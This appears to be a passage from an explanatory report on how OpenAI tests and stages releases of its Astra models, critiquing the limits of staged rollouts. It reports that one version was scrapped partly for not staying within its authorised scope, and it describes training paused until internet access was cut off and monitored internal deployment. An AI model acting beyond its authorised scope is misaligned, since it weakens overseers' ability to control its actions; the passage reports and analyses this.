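Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also scrapped an entire version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, partly because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It had briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI evidently could not apply Astra's earlier results to the model's successor, so each new version needs its own tests.

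On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment with close monitoring, and external deployment with protections against misuse and misalignment at scale.

Releasing a model to selected groups first limits how many people a failure can harm, but the groups are not chosen at random. Vetted security professionals and paying customers may use a model differently from everyone else, for reasons that nobody records, so a low failure rate among them may not hold for the public. The time between stages also limits what a staged release can find. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October, free users were due to get it a day after paying users, The Free Press Journal reports. That may be long enough to notice a crash, but not a harm that takes months to develop.
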